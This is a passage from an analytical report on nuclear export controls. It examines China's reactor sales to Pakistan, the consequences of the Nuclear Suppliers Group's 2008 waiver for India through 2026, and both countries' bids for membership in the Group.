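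### Two reactors at Kudankulam

Russia relied on the other exception, which covers earlier contracts, to build two 1,000 MW reactors at Kudankulam in southern India. The Soviet Union had agreed to supply them in 1988, four years before the Group required full-scope safeguards. The project stalled when the Soviet Union collapsed, and Russia and India revived it in June 1998, weeks after India's nuclear tests. Construction began in 2002, and the reactors entered commercial operation in 2014 and 2017.

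One can dispute whether a deal revised in 1998 still counts as a contract from 1988, but Russia applied the old agreement only to the two reactors it named. It did not agree to build more at the same site until December 2008, after the Group had adopted the waiver. China interpreted its own earlier agreement with Pakistan much more broadly.

### What China declared when it joined

China considered its sales to Pakistan before it joined any supplier group. In 1991 it contracted to build Chashma 1, a 325 MW reactor in Pakistan's Punjab province. When the United States asked it in 1995 to join either the Group or the Zangger Committee, it chose the committee, which does not require full-scope safeguards. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, gave this history in the House Committee on International Relations' *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004).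 He also said Chinese officials had been asking since 2002 how the Group treated existing contracts.

China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 26 January 2004, agreed on 4 May to supply Pakistan's Chashma 2 reactor, and became a member on 10 June. For states that join later, the exception covers contracts made before their membership took effect, so China could sign a contract after applying and still fulfil it. The Arms Control Association noted that the sale was contrary to the guidelines but that China would be free to complete it.

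Wolf defended China's admission by arguing that its industry would have to follow the same rules as everyone else's, and told the committee that "the NSG is not a social club." Estonia, Lithuania and Malta had applied at the same time, and Russia was unenthusiastic about the two Baltic states. In response, 21 European governments asked to discuss all four applications together, so China's had to wait for the plenary, but all four states were admitted.

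Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that China could one day justify more reactors as "follow on contracts". He wanted a written account of exactly what the Pakistani contract covered before China was admitted. His colleague Gary Ackerman asked Wolf whether he had seen the contract, and Wolf said he had not. The State Department had asked China for "full information" about its exports but, as far as Wolf knew, had not asked for the contract itself.

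"Well, maybe we did not think about asking for the contract," Wolf said. He also doubted that China would cause the sort of trouble Russia had caused over India.

The Group thus admitted China without defining the limits of its exception. In the terms used by Koremenos and colleagues, China did make concessions to join, since it had adopted export controls modelled on the Group's lists and promised to require full-scope safeguards. But these concessions did not restrict sales to Pakistan, the customer for which the safeguards requirement mattered most. Hibbs (2010) writes in *The Breach* that China told the Group on joining that an existing agreement with Pakistan committed it to build Chashma 2. By his account, Pakistan sought Chashma 3 and 4 afterwards.

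### From Chashma 3 to Chashma 5

China has since agreed to build five more reactors for Pakistan. It has never asked the Group for a waiver.

| Reactors | Agreement | Capacity of each | Basis under the Group's rules | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 | 1991 | 325 MW | China was not a member | Operating since 2000 |
| Chashma 2 | May 2004 | About 325 MW | Contract made before membership | Operating since 2011 |
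| Chashma 3 and 4 | Financing agreed February 2010 | 340 MW | China claimed cover under its pre-2004 agreement | Operating since 2016 and 2017 |
| Karachi 2 and 3 | 2013 | About 1,100 MW | The same claim | Operating since 2021 and 2022 |
| Chashma 5 | June 2023 | 1,200 MW | No waiver; only the same claim could cover it | Under construction since December 2024 |

Sources disagree on the capacity of Chashma 3 and 4. The Washington Times (2010) gives 650 MW for each, but that is probably their combined capacity. The American Foreign Policy Council puts the cost at $1.9 billion, of which China would finance 80%.

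The IAEA approved safeguards for both reactors, so China met its obligation under the NPT. But Pakistan did not satisfy the Group's stricter rule, so the State Department insisted that the Group was the proper place to discuss the sale. China replied that it did not need to take the sale to the Group because the reactors were grandfathered.

American officials rejected this in the spring of 2010, and in July one said that the United States would vote against the sale in the Group (reported in The Washington Times). But China had not asked for an exemption, so there was nothing to vote on. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) describes members preparing for another "testy tete-a-tete" with China at their June 2011 meeting in Noordwijk. By then, Pakistan was already preparing the ground for Chashma 3.

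The United States had reasons not to press harder. In 2010 it wanted China to support sanctions on Iran, put pressure on North Korea and let its currency rise. Hibbs expected the United States to accept the sale reluctantly, and he advised against trying to expel China, which was then building 60% of the reactors under construction worldwide. Outside the Group, China could have exported enrichment and reprocessing technology without being bound by any shared rules. France had won its concessions in 1975 because other suppliers feared it would do the same.

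China's argument was even harder to defend for the Karachi reactors. They are at a different site, have about three times the capacity of the earlier units, and use a design that Chinese engineers completed only in the 2010s. A framework agreement from before 2004 might cover reactors that nobody had yet designed if it were worded broadly enough, but it would then let China sell Pakistan reactors indefinitely, and the guidelines' exception was for completing earlier commitments. Hibbs (2013) suggested that the two governments might also be using the project to press the Group to give Pakistan an exemption like India's.

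China and Pakistan agreed on 20 June 2023 to build Chashma 5, which will be the largest reactor at the site, according to *About China-Pak Nuclear Deal*, a summary by the Indian coaching firm Vajiram & Ravi. China had joined the Group nineteen years earlier but was still signing new contracts with a buyer that did not meet the Group's main condition.

### Pakistan's request for the same terms

Pakistan would have preferred its own exemption. In 2006 it criticised the American agreement with India while asking for a similar one, and the United States "repeatedly ruled out such a possibility", according to the Arms Control Association. The United States refused chiefly because of A. Q. Khan's network.

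Pakistan kept asking for nuclear cooperation, and in July 2010 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said in Pakistan that the United States would be willing over time to discuss it. Her statement was softer than the earlier refusals, but it set no conditions for Pakistan to meet. Meanwhile, at the United Nations Conference on Disarmament, Pakistan blocked talks on a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons, and cited the India waiver as a reason. India had promised to work for the same treaty to get the waiver.

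### Did the waiver cause the Chinese sales?

Milhollin predicted such sales in his U.S. Senate testimony of April 2006. Four years later, when China was preparing to sell Pakistan the Chashma 3 and 4 reactors, Hibbs called the India agreement the precedent that had "opened the door". The Diplomat (2015) calls the idea that the agreement was a catalyst a "false proposition", because nuclear cooperation between China and Pakistan began decades earlier.

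The early contracts support The Diplomat's argument. China agreed to build Chashma 1 fourteen years before Bush and Singh's announcement, and Chashma 2 fourteen months before it. Lantos warned about follow-on contracts in May 2004, when nobody was proposing an exemption for India. The United States was already concerned about Chinese help to Pakistan in 1996, when, according to Kan's *China’s Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*, it was considering sanctions.

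But China's old relationship with Pakistan does not explain the timing. Hibbs writes that Pakistan had sought the Chashma 3 and 4 reactors since 2004 and that China held back until American, French, Japanese and Russian companies were about to sell to India. If he is right, the waiver affected when China acted. He also thought that China expected something in return for not blocking India's exemption.

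The two governments' statements do not fit either account neatly. Pakistan argued for equal treatment, which depends on the waiver. China's legal argument did not mention India and would have been no stronger or weaker if the Group had refused India in 2008. If China believed the waiver entitled Pakistan to reactors, the obvious course was to ask for a second waiver, as it had hinted during the Vienna talks, but it chose a justification that needed nobody's consent.

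Chinese and Pakistani files may hold better evidence. The text of the pre-2004 agreement would show whether it provided for more than Chashma 2. If it did, China was carrying out an old plan and the waiver was at most a convenient excuse. Records of how China answered Pakistan between 2004 and 2008 would be even more useful. If China refused because of the Group's rules and then agreed after September 2008, that would suggest the waiver was a cause. If the delay came from arguments over money, or from a wish to finish Chashma 2 first, the waiver would look like a pretext.

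On the public evidence, China would probably have been willing to supply Pakistan without the waiver, but the waiver made American objections easier to dismiss. It explains the later sales less well, because by 2013 China had a large reactor of its own to export and few foreign buyers. China would have had reason to offer Pakistan that reactor whatever India was allowed to buy.

Russia's fuel sales are better evidence that favouring India loosened the rules for others. Russia had stopped supplying Tarapur under pressure, said publicly that it would not resume, and then resumed after the United States changed its policy. However, it resumed because of the American announcement of 2005, not the waiver, which was still more than two years away. Russia's first sale, in 2001, also came before any American exception for India.

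*A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) argues that great-power rivalry entered the Group largely through its deliberations about India. The quarrel over Tarapur suggests that other members were bending the rules for valued customers before the United States did.

### Asking permission and doing without it

The waiver let India buy from any supplier, while China's reading of its old agreement let Pakistan buy only from China, and Pakistan also depended on Chinese financing. India had to make commitments to get its exemption, and members of the group must report what they sell to India. Pakistan only had to accept safeguards on the reactors it bought.

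The Group's consensus rule makes it easier for a seller not to ask for an exemption. If China had requested one for Pakistan, any other member could have blocked it. China instead claimed that it needed none, and could then block any collective response. The Bush administration spent almost three years on consultations over India's exemption. It chose to ask partly because it had assured Congress that it would not undercut the Group, while China faced no comparable demand at home.

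Members that wanted something in exchange for the Chinese sales had no leverage, because China had not asked for a waiver that they could withhold. Hibbs proposed that China and Pakistan help to open the fissile material talks, or at least work together on guarding Pakistan's nuclear sites. The Heritage Foundation, in *U.S. Should Press China to Abide by NSG Rules on Pakistani Nuclear*, wanted Pakistan to punish those who had spread weapons technology, above all Khan. Any of these could have been a condition of a waiver.

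## What followed from the waiver, 2008 to 2026

### Uranium arrived within months

The waiver helped to end a fuel shortage that had cut Indian reactors to about half of their capacity in 2008 (Budhwar, *Ensuring Fuel Security for India's Nuclear Energy Expansion*, 2026). India had imported no uranium in 2007 or 2008, according to the Department of Atomic Energy, which runs the country's nuclear programme. The French company Areva signed the first contract on 17 December 2008, agreeing to sell 300 tonnes, according to the official list reprinted by the news site Newsroom24x7 (2018). The Russian state company TVEL followed in February 2009. Reactor use then rose from 61% of capacity in 2009–10 to 79% in 2011–12, according to the department.

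The table adds up the yearly deliveries that the government has reported to parliament, most recently in the Department of Atomic Energy's *Uranium Imports* (2025). The figures are in tonnes and combine ore concentrate with finished fuel pellets. Indian financial years begin in April.

| Period | France | Russia | Kazakhstan | Canada | Uzbekistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 to 2010–11 | 300 | 388 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
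| 2011–12 to 2014–15 | 0 | 1,185 | 1,496 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015–16 to December 2017 | 0 | 533 | 1,924 | 2,474 | 0 |
| 2018–19 to 2020–21 | 0 | 57 | 4,558 | 2,988 | 0 |
| 2021–22 and 2022–23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023–24 and 2024–25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 |

These deliveries total about 17,100 tonnes. Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25* reports the government's total as 18,842.6 tonnes. Much of the difference is probably Kazakh uranium that arrived in early 2018, a period missing from the yearly figures.

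The United States, which had done the most to open the market, is not in the table. Canada, whose reactor made the plutonium for India's 1974 test, became the second-largest supplier. In March 2026 the Canadian company Cameco agreed to sell India nearly 22 million pounds of ore concentrate between 2027 and 2035, for about C$2.6 billion. By Budhwar's conversion, that is about 8,300 tonnes of uranium, or more than 900 tonnes a year.

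India's electricity generation from imported uranium rose from 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 to 39.2 billion in 2024–25. The waiver does not account for all of this growth. Russia could have fuelled the first two Kudankulam reactors under its 1988 agreement. Those reactors had produced more than 132 billion kilowatt-hours by April 2026, according to Indian Defense News' *India's Nuclear Surge* (2026). India also opened new mines after 2008, which eased the shortage in the reactors that run on domestic fuel. But France, Canada and Kazakhstan belong to the Group and could not have sold India uranium for its other civil reactors without the waiver.

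### Why nobody but Russia built reactors

*Can the Shanti Act kickstart India's nuclear renaissance?* (Kumar, 2026) recounts that foreign companies announced at least six nuclear power projects in India in the first wave of agreements after the waiver. The largest was Areva's plan for six reactors of 1,730 MW each at Jaitapur, on the west coast. In September 2026 the Russian state company Rosatom still described itself as the only foreign firm building a nuclear plant in India. It was working on four more units at Kudankulam, but none was running yet, so eighteen years after the waiver no reactor that India bought under it had produced electricity.

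Nuclear power supplied 3.1% of India's electricity in 2024–25, almost the same share Ashton Carter cited in 2006 when he dismissed the energy case for the deal. Condoleezza Rice's forecast of 3,000 to 5,000 American jobs depended mainly on reactor sales that did not happen.

The main legal obstacle came from India's own parliament, which passed the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act in 2010. International conventions make a plant's operator solely liable for a nuclear accident, so companies that sell reactors do not have to insure themselves against one, but the Act let the operator recover money from a supplier if defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. Many legislators had in mind the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a gas leak from a pesticide plant owned by an American company's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people. *Nuclear Power in India*, a country profile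 from the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, calls the law's conflict with the conventions "fundamental" and says it limits the supply of foreign technology.

For a private company such as Westinghouse or General Electric, one accident could have cost far more than the profit on a reactor. Rosatom, backed by the Russian state, was better able to carry the risk. Areva was also state-owned but built nothing at Jaitapur, so liability cannot be the whole explanation. Kumar describes protests that began soon after companies announced the projects. The vendors also had troubles of their own, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 after heavy losses on reactors in the United States.

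### The SHANTI Act

In December 2025 India replaced the liability law and its Atomic Energy Act of 1962 with a single statute, the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act, or SHANTI Act. It lets private companies build, own and operate nuclear plants, which only the state could do before. The government keeps control of enrichment, spent fuel and heavy water. According to *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the changes also cap the liability of equipment suppliers and aim to bring back General Electric, Westinghouse and the French company EDF.

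Operators remain liable up to a limit that ranges from 1 billion rupees for small facilities to 30 billion for large ones, according to Indian Defense News' *India Modernises Nuclear Sector With SHANTI Act* (2026). The ceiling for any one accident is 300 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, or around $400 million. The Financial Express' *From 8.78 GW to 100 GW* reports that the government would pay beyond a set threshold and plans to finance a liability fund from a levy on nuclear electricity.

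MP-IDSA's *SHANTI Act and India’s Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*, a commentary from an Indian defence institute, points out that a company incorporated abroad cannot hold a licence. Westinghouse could therefore sell reactors to an Indian operator or form a joint venture with it, but could not run a plant in its own name.

The Indian government published draft rules on 14 August 2026 and opened them to public comment. According to Rai's *Nuclear draft rules set safety norms for private operators*, a foreign reactor design would need approval from its home country's regulator and would have to be operating already outside India. These requirements favour established large reactors over the small designs that many companies are now promoting. Later that month, the American nuclear industry was preparing detailed comments (*US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India*,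 The New Indian Express, 2026).

Companies had made no firm commitments by October. In Rediff's *India eyes 30 GW private nuclear capacity by 2047* (2026), Ajit Kumar Mohanty, who heads India's Atomic Energy Commission, said private firms were still assessing technologies, fuel, land and partners. He expected a couple of them to be running reactors within five years, but he also put construction at five to seven years, so they would have to start almost at once. The law firm King, Stubb & Kasiva cautioned on 27 October, in *Small Modular Reactors In India* (2026), that projects still depended on the Act's commencement provisions, the rules and individual approvals.

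Westinghouse's announcements give no sign of an Indian order. In a press release of 28 October, Westinghouse (2026) listed Poland, Bulgaria and Ukraine as countries that had chosen its AP1000 reactor and mentioned other possible sites in Europe, the Middle East and North America.

India wants 100 GW of nuclear capacity by 2047, up from about 9 GW now, and Mohanty expects private companies to provide 30 GW. At his figure of 250 million rupees per megawatt, their share would cost 7.5 trillion rupees. The new law removes one reason for American firms to avoid the Indian market, but buyers will still have to raise that money, and Indian companies already build heavy-water reactors themselves.

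### Australia's long delay

Australia joined the consensus for the waiver in 2008 but continued to refuse uranium sales to states outside the NPT. The governing Labor Party dropped that policy in 2011, and Australia and India signed a cooperation agreement in 2014, which took effect in November 2015. Sharma reports in *Australia uranium exports* that Australia shipped India no uranium after that, apart from a small sample in 2017.

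The dispute arose because Australia requires its customers to track Australian uranium through every stage of use, and India resisted reporting of that kind beyond what the IAEA already required. Australia's parliamentary review in 2015 had raised questions about how India would account for the material, whether safeguarded and unsafeguarded uranium might mix in Indian plants, and what would happen if India enriched or reprocessed it. A parliamentary committee recommended that sales wait until India had met conditions on its nuclear regulator, inspections and plans for closing old reactors.

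Australia and India settled the procedures for tracking the uranium after nearly two years of talks, according to The Indian Express' *Australian uranium fuels next phase in India's n-programme*, and signed an administrative arrangement in Melbourne on 9 July 2026. According to the joint statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Uranium From Australia Will Boost India's Nuclear Energy Plans* (2026), the uranium is for "exclusively peaceful purposes" and under IAEA safeguards. Companies can now negotiate contracts, but the arrangement does not commit anyone to sell.

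A member of the Group could thus demand more than the waiver required, and hold out for it for over a decade. Japan also added a condition when it signed an agreement with India in 2016. In an accompanying note, Japanese negotiators recorded that Pranab Mukherjee's statement of 5 September 2008, which included a moratorium on testing, was the essential basis for cooperation, and that Japan could end the agreement if India broke that commitment. Japan had failed to get this condition clearly into the waiver. India had other suppliers, however, so it could do without Australian uranium while it argued with Australia.

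### What the inspectors cover

India operates 24 power reactors. Budhwar writes that eight of them are outside IAEA safeguards, which leaves 16 inside. She also gives the number inside as 14, but that figure does not fit her own total and probably comes from the 2006 separation plan. That plan also left eight reactors outside safeguards. The reactors India has added since then have come under inspection, as Srivastava predicted, largely because they would otherwise have to compete for scarce Indian uranium.

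India signed its additional protocol in 2009 and brought it into force in July 2014. In most countries, an additional protocol gives inspectors short-notice access to places the government has not declared as nuclear sites, so they can look for hidden nuclear work. India's version omits this access and mainly requires India to report its nuclear exports and make it easier for inspectors to enter the country. Searching for a secret weapons programme would have had little purpose in a state with an open one, but the additional protocol had sounded more extensive when the Group listed it among India's commitments.

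### Uranium for power and uranium for weapons

Critics had warned since 2006 that imported fuel would free up India's own uranium for weapons. Kimball, in *Unfinished Business for the NSG*, expected the imports to let India make bomb material faster. Budhwar's figures allow a rough estimate of how much uranium the imports free up.

Six of the eight uninspected reactors produce 220 MW each and two produce 540 MW each, for a total of 2,400 MW, the capacity that Budhwar says runs on domestic fuel. Each smaller reactor needs about 45 tonnes of uranium dioxide a year and each larger one about 100, so the eight need about (6 × 45) + (2 × 100) = 470 tonnes a year. The government said in the Department of Atomic Energy's *Import of Nuclear Fuel* (2022) that domestic production was adequate for these reactors. Suppose that Indian mines supply exactly 470 tonnes a year.

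The inspected reactors use around 800 tonnes of imported uranium a year. If imports stopped and India divided its own 470 tonnes in proportion to need, the inspected reactors would take 63% of it (800 ÷ (800 + 470)), or about 300 tonnes. The imports therefore free roughly 300 tonnes of Indian uranium a year for the uninspected reactors.

Three hundred tonnes of uranium dioxide contain about 260 tonnes of uranium. A heavy-water reactor run to produce weapons material yields roughly 0.9 kilograms of plutonium per tonne of uranium. India could therefore in theory make some 240 kilograms of plutonium a year from the freed uranium, enough for about 40 weapons at 6 kilograms each.

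India does not seem to have come close to this theoretical rate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in January 2008 and about 180 in January 2025, an increase of about seven a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated that India had about 680 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium at the start of 2023, give or take 160. Three years of production at the theoretical rate would have made more than that.

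Most outside analysts attribute India's weapons plutonium to two research reactors near Mumbai, CIRUS and the larger Dhruva. India closed CIRUS in 2010 under the separation plan. Dhruva uses only a few tens of tonnes of uranium a year, and an Indian government short of fuel would have supplied Dhruva before any power station. If this is right, the arsenal would have grown at much the same pace without the waiver, and India mostly used the freed uranium to make electricity in the eight uninspected reactors.

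This reasoning is weakened by the fact that nobody outside India can see what happens in those eight reactors, and estimates of the arsenal depend partly on the assumption that India does not use them for weapons. If India has stored plutonium from them without building warheads, that plutonium would not appear in the warhead count. The critics were right that the deal gave India this option, but the public estimates give little reason to think that India has used it.

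India's capacity to make plutonium is also still growing. Its prototype fast breeder reactor, which the Bush administration had failed to bring under safeguards, first sustained a chain reaction on 6 April 2026. Any weapons material the reactor makes would not come directly from imported fuel, but it would result partly from concessions American negotiators made in 2006.

Pakistan had no waiver, but its arsenal grew at almost the same rate over the same years, from about 60 warheads to about 170 by the Stockholm institute's estimates. Pakistani officials cite India's access to uranium as a reason for the build-up, and that access may have made them more committed to it. But they also had older reasons, including India's larger army and its war plans, and Pakistan had begun to build more plutonium reactors at Khushab before 2008.

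### Testing, exports and the fuel reserve

India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and no Indian counterpart to A. Q. Khan's network has come to light. Both facts fit what supporters of the waiver promised, but they are weak evidence that the waiver caused India's good conduct. India had already gone ten years without a test when the Group granted the waiver, and it had guarded its technology while under sanctions.

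Trade did give India more to lose from a nuclear test, because far more of its electricity now depends on foreign fuel. India has reduced that potential loss by stockpiling uranium. In the three years to March 2021 it imported more than 7,500 tonnes of ore concentrate from Kazakhstan and Canada, over nine years' supply at 800 tonnes a year. It then imported nothing for two years, and the department reported that its stock was adequate for the inspected reactors. Howard Berman's committee had worried in 2007 that such a reserve would let India withstand a suspension of trade. A government considering a test today would have to expect several years of tight fuel supply rather than an immediate shutdown. The reactors at Kudankulam and Tarapur need enriched fuel from Russia, but Russia opposed an automatic cut-off in 2008.

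### The enrichment and reprocessing rule of 2011

In June 2011, at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, the Group agreed that members should not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state outside the NPT. This removed an option that the waiver had left open to India. The buyer must also have an additional protocol in force or, for Argentina and Brazil, their joint inspection arrangement with the IAEA.

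The members had been arguing about such a rule since 2004, when the United States proposed banning these sales to any country that did not already have the technology. Many governments preferred a list of criteria. By May 2008 Washington had accepted criteria but wanted all equipment to be supplied as "black boxes" that only the supplier could open and own. Kimball records that Canada blocked the package over the black-box condition and that Brazil objected to the additional protocol requirement. The exception for Argentina and Brazil addressed Brazil's objection.

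Indian newspapers and opposition parties denounced the rule as a reversal of the 2008 decision, according to World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*. The waiver tied such sales to the general guidelines, so the members could legally narrow India's exemption without amending the waiver, and they did so by adding the new criteria to paragraph 6. The restriction that Ireland, New Zealand and the other objectors had demanded without success in Vienna now applied to everyone.

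India lost little in practice, since it had its own reprocessing plants and no supplier had offered to sell it one. The greater loss was to its standing, because the joint statement of 2005 had promised India the same benefits as other states with advanced nuclear technology, and the new rule again required NPT membership. Because India has promised to follow the Group's guidelines, it is also expected to apply the rule to its own exports and refuse such technology to any country in the same legal position.

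The waiver contributed to the rule, because Rice had promised Congress that she would seek such a rule. But the Khan network had started the debate in 2004, before Bush and Singh made their deal, and the Group might well have reached a similar text without India's case.

### Pakistan and the fissile-material treaty

India had promised to work for a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. Governments would have to negotiate it in the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva that decides by consensus. They had agreed on a mandate in 1995 but had never held sustained talks, mainly because China, the United States and others could not agree on what else to negotiate at the same time.

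In May 2009, eight months after the waiver, the Conference on Disarmament at last adopted a programme of work that included negotiating a fissile material cut-off treaty. Pakistan joined the consensus but then prevented the programme from starting, and since 2010 it has openly refused to let negotiations begin.

Pakistani diplomats gave two main reasons. They argued that a treaty that only stopped new production would leave India with a permanent lead in existing stocks, which they wanted any negotiation to cover too. They also argued that the waiver would widen that lead by freeing Indian uranium for weapons, and they complained of discrimination.

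It is hard to blame the waiver alone for Pakistan's refusal, because Pakistan knew the waiver's terms when it agreed to the programme in 2009 and had been concerned about existing stocks since before the Group's decision. Pakistan was also expanding its own plutonium production, which gave it a reason to delay the treaty regardless of what India could import. But the waiver did make the refusal easier to defend, because Pakistan could say that the governments pressing it to accept a limit had just relaxed one for India. India could also support the treaty without being bound by it as long as Pakistan blocked it.

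### The treaty's members and the missing second waiver

The waiver also contradicted what the NPT's members had agreed at their 1995 review conference, which was that new nuclear supply contracts should require full-scope safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They repeated this in 2000. All the governments that let the waiver pass in 2008 had joined in at least one of those decisions.

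The parties' 2010 action plan was milder. It encouraged suppliers to consider whether a buyer had brought its safeguards obligations into force, which India could satisfy with its existing agreement. Several non-aligned governments continued to criticise nuclear trade with states outside the treaty, but suppliers with Indian contracts had little interest in restoring the older language. The 2015 and 2022 conferences failed to agree on a final document for reasons unrelated to India. The first broke down over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the second over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

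Opponents of the deal had expected other states to seek similar exemptions. Israel had circulated criteria in 2007 under which suppliers could trade with states outside the NPT, and Pakistan asked repeatedly for India's terms. The Group has granted neither an exemption. Brazil, Argentina and South Korea, the friendly countries that Robert Gallucci thought might follow India's example, have all remained in the treaty without nuclear weapons.

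The waiver was a poor model for other countries, partly because it named only India and set no criteria that another country could meet. A government that gave up its treaty obligations in the hope of similar treatment would have faced years of sanctions and then needed a sponsor willing to press every other member to agree. China was a possible sponsor for Pakistan but never asked for a waiver on its behalf.

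## India's and Pakistan's applications for membership, 2010 to 2026

### What a seat would add to the waiver

The 2008 waiver let India buy nuclear goods but gave it no vote in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 2010 the United States supported India's bid for membership. India has never published a full list of its reasons for wanting to join, and according to Hibbs, its long hostility to the Group's mission has made some members suspicious of its motives.

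Better access to trade is the weakest of India's reasons for seeking membership. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, argues that a seat would add little to India's supply of fuel, equipment or engineering services, because the waiver already lets members sell them to India. In 2016 India linked membership to its efforts against climate change. Hibbs thinks India can meet its climate targets without a seat, and officials in supplier countries regard India's liability law as the main obstacle to its reactor projects.

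India would gain more from a vote on the Group's future rules. In June 2011, seven months after President Obama endorsed India's membership, the Group barred sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to states outside the NPT. As a member, India could have blocked that rule. India would also help decide what goes on the control lists, which matters because it hopes to export reactors.

Membership would also protect the waiver, although it is already fairly safe. Hibbs considers the risk of revocation minimal because revocation, too, would require consensus. A seat would make the most difference if India tested another nuclear weapon. India could then block a collective end to trade by withholding its own consent, instead of relying on a friendly supplier to do so, unless the other members agreed to exclude India from the decision.

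As a member, India would also be told when other members refuse an export licence. Almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. India is one of those states, so its officials could learn which purchases other governments had noticed and stopped. This gives members a reason to be careful about admitting it.

Status was another reason for India to seek membership. As a member, India would help to write the rules that suppliers had first drawn up in response to its own nuclear test, while keeping its weapons programme and without signing the NPT. India had condemned the Group for three decades as an unjust cartel directed against it, and Hibbs describes how Indian officials and commentators had to explain to their own public why the country now wanted to join.

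### Five factors and the place of the treaty

The Group has no fixed entry test. In 2001 it adopted guidance listing five factors for members to consider when a government applies. In the terms of its published account of its own work, INFCIRC/539, they are:

- the ability to supply items on the Group's control lists;
- adherence to the guidelines, and action in accordance with them;
- enforcement of a domestic export control system with a basis in law;
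- adherence to the NPT, a regional treaty on a nuclear-weapon-free zone, or "an equivalent international nuclear non-proliferation agreement", and full compliance with it;
- support for international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery vehicles.

India has a good case on four of the five membership factors. The dispute is over the treaty factor, because India has signed neither the NPT nor any of the regional treaties.

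The word "equivalent" helps India less than it might seem to. Argentina joined the Group in 1994 and the NPT in 1995, and Brazil joined the Group in 1996 and the NPT in 1998. Both had already given up the option of nuclear weapons without the NPT, by joining the Latin American treaty that bans them and accepting safeguards on all their nuclear material. India's safeguards agreement and additional protocol are international agreements, but they do not restrict its weapons programme, and its other promises of 2008 are mostly statements of its own policy.

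India has a stronger case when it argues that an applicant need not satisfy every factor. Hibbs points out that the guidance treats the NPT as one factor "among others" and does not expressly require a new member to be a party to it. France was outside the treaty when it helped found the Group.

Opponents of India's admission have described the Group's membership rule as stricter than it is. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* (2016) gives good standing in the NPT as a requirement for membership. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2016) published an interview in which Wang Qun, the head of its arms control department, called NPT membership "a mandatory standard". The Group's own wording supports neither claim. Practice gives them some support, since all 48 members are now parties to the treaty (Hibbs 2016). The consensus rule also makes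 the distinction between a factor and a requirement less important, because any member can treat a factor as mandatory by refusing every applicant that fails it.

### From Obama's promise to two applications

Obama announced American support for India's membership during a visit to India in November 2010. He promised to back its entry into four export control bodies "in a phased manner" and to encourage changes in their criteria. Hibbs writes that India was to join the Missile Technology Control Regime first, then the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and finally the bodies for conventional arms and for chemical and biological goods. Washington expected to obtain consensus within a few years, as it had for the waiver.

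In May 2011 the United States gave the members a discussion paper with two ways to admit India despite the treaty factor. They could rewrite the factors to describe India's situation, or they could recognise that the factors were not mandatory and a candidate need not meet them all. Rewriting the factors would have required consensus on new wording and invited other governments to propose their own conditions. The second option would have kept the existing wording, but every member would still have had to agree that India's record outweighed its absence from the NPT. Neither option would by itself have obliged India to promise more than it had in 2008.

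The members discussed the matter for five years in what they called a "structured dialogue" but reached no agreement. Hibbs explains that full membership, which brings a veto, was harder to grant than an exemption.

The Hindu's *Early decision on India's entry remains in larger global interest* (2016), an extract from an official briefing, dates India's application for membership to 12 May 2016. Pakistan told the IAEA on 18 May that it would adhere to the Group's guidelines, and applied the next day, according to IDSA's *India and the NSG Membership*, a commentary from an Indian defence institute. India had made the same promise in 2008. Participants told Hibbs that China had encouraged Pakistan to apply alongside India.

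Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who then chaired the Group, recommended holding a special plenary before the regular one in June to consider the applications. No nuclear-armed state outside the NPT had applied before.

### The Seoul plenary

The Group met in Seoul on 23 and 24 June 2016, and India hoped for a decision on its application. Obama had restated his support to Prime Minister Narendra Modi in Washington earlier that month, but diplomats had told Reuters that China was leading the resistance and that New Zealand, Ireland, Turkey, South Africa and Austria were also opposed. Indian news reports later named Brazil and Switzerland as doubters too, although Switzerland had announced its support when Modi visited less than three weeks before the meeting.

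On the first evening, the members discussed India's application at a special meeting. NDTV reported that China and "a number of other countries" opposed it because India had not signed the NPT. India's foreign ministry blamed one country, which it did not name, for raising procedural obstacles.

Wang denied that China had opposed India. He said that the entry of states outside the NPT had never been on the Group's agenda, so no government could have been for or against it. The Indian spokesman, Vikas Swarup, answered such arguments by saying that the discussions were "certainly not hypothetical". Both statements may have been narrowly accurate if the members discussed India at length in a session outside the formal agenda.

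The Nuclear Suppliers Group's public statement (2016) did not name India or Pakistan in connection with membership. It reported that members had discussed the technical, legal and political aspects of participation by states outside the NPT and would continue to do so. This framing suited China because it turned a debate about India into one about non-NPT states in general, including Pakistan.

The smaller objectors were also in an easier position than in 2008, when the United States had isolated them one by one and none had wanted to be the last holdout. As long as China objected, they could keep their doubts without having to defend a veto alone.

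### Criteria before names

China wanted the members to agree on a formula for all states outside the NPT before considering individual applicants. The order matters because members writing general criteria have to keep Pakistan in mind. If the criteria matched what India had already done, Pakistan and China could say that the members had written them to fit India. India wanted the members to judge it only on its own qualifications.

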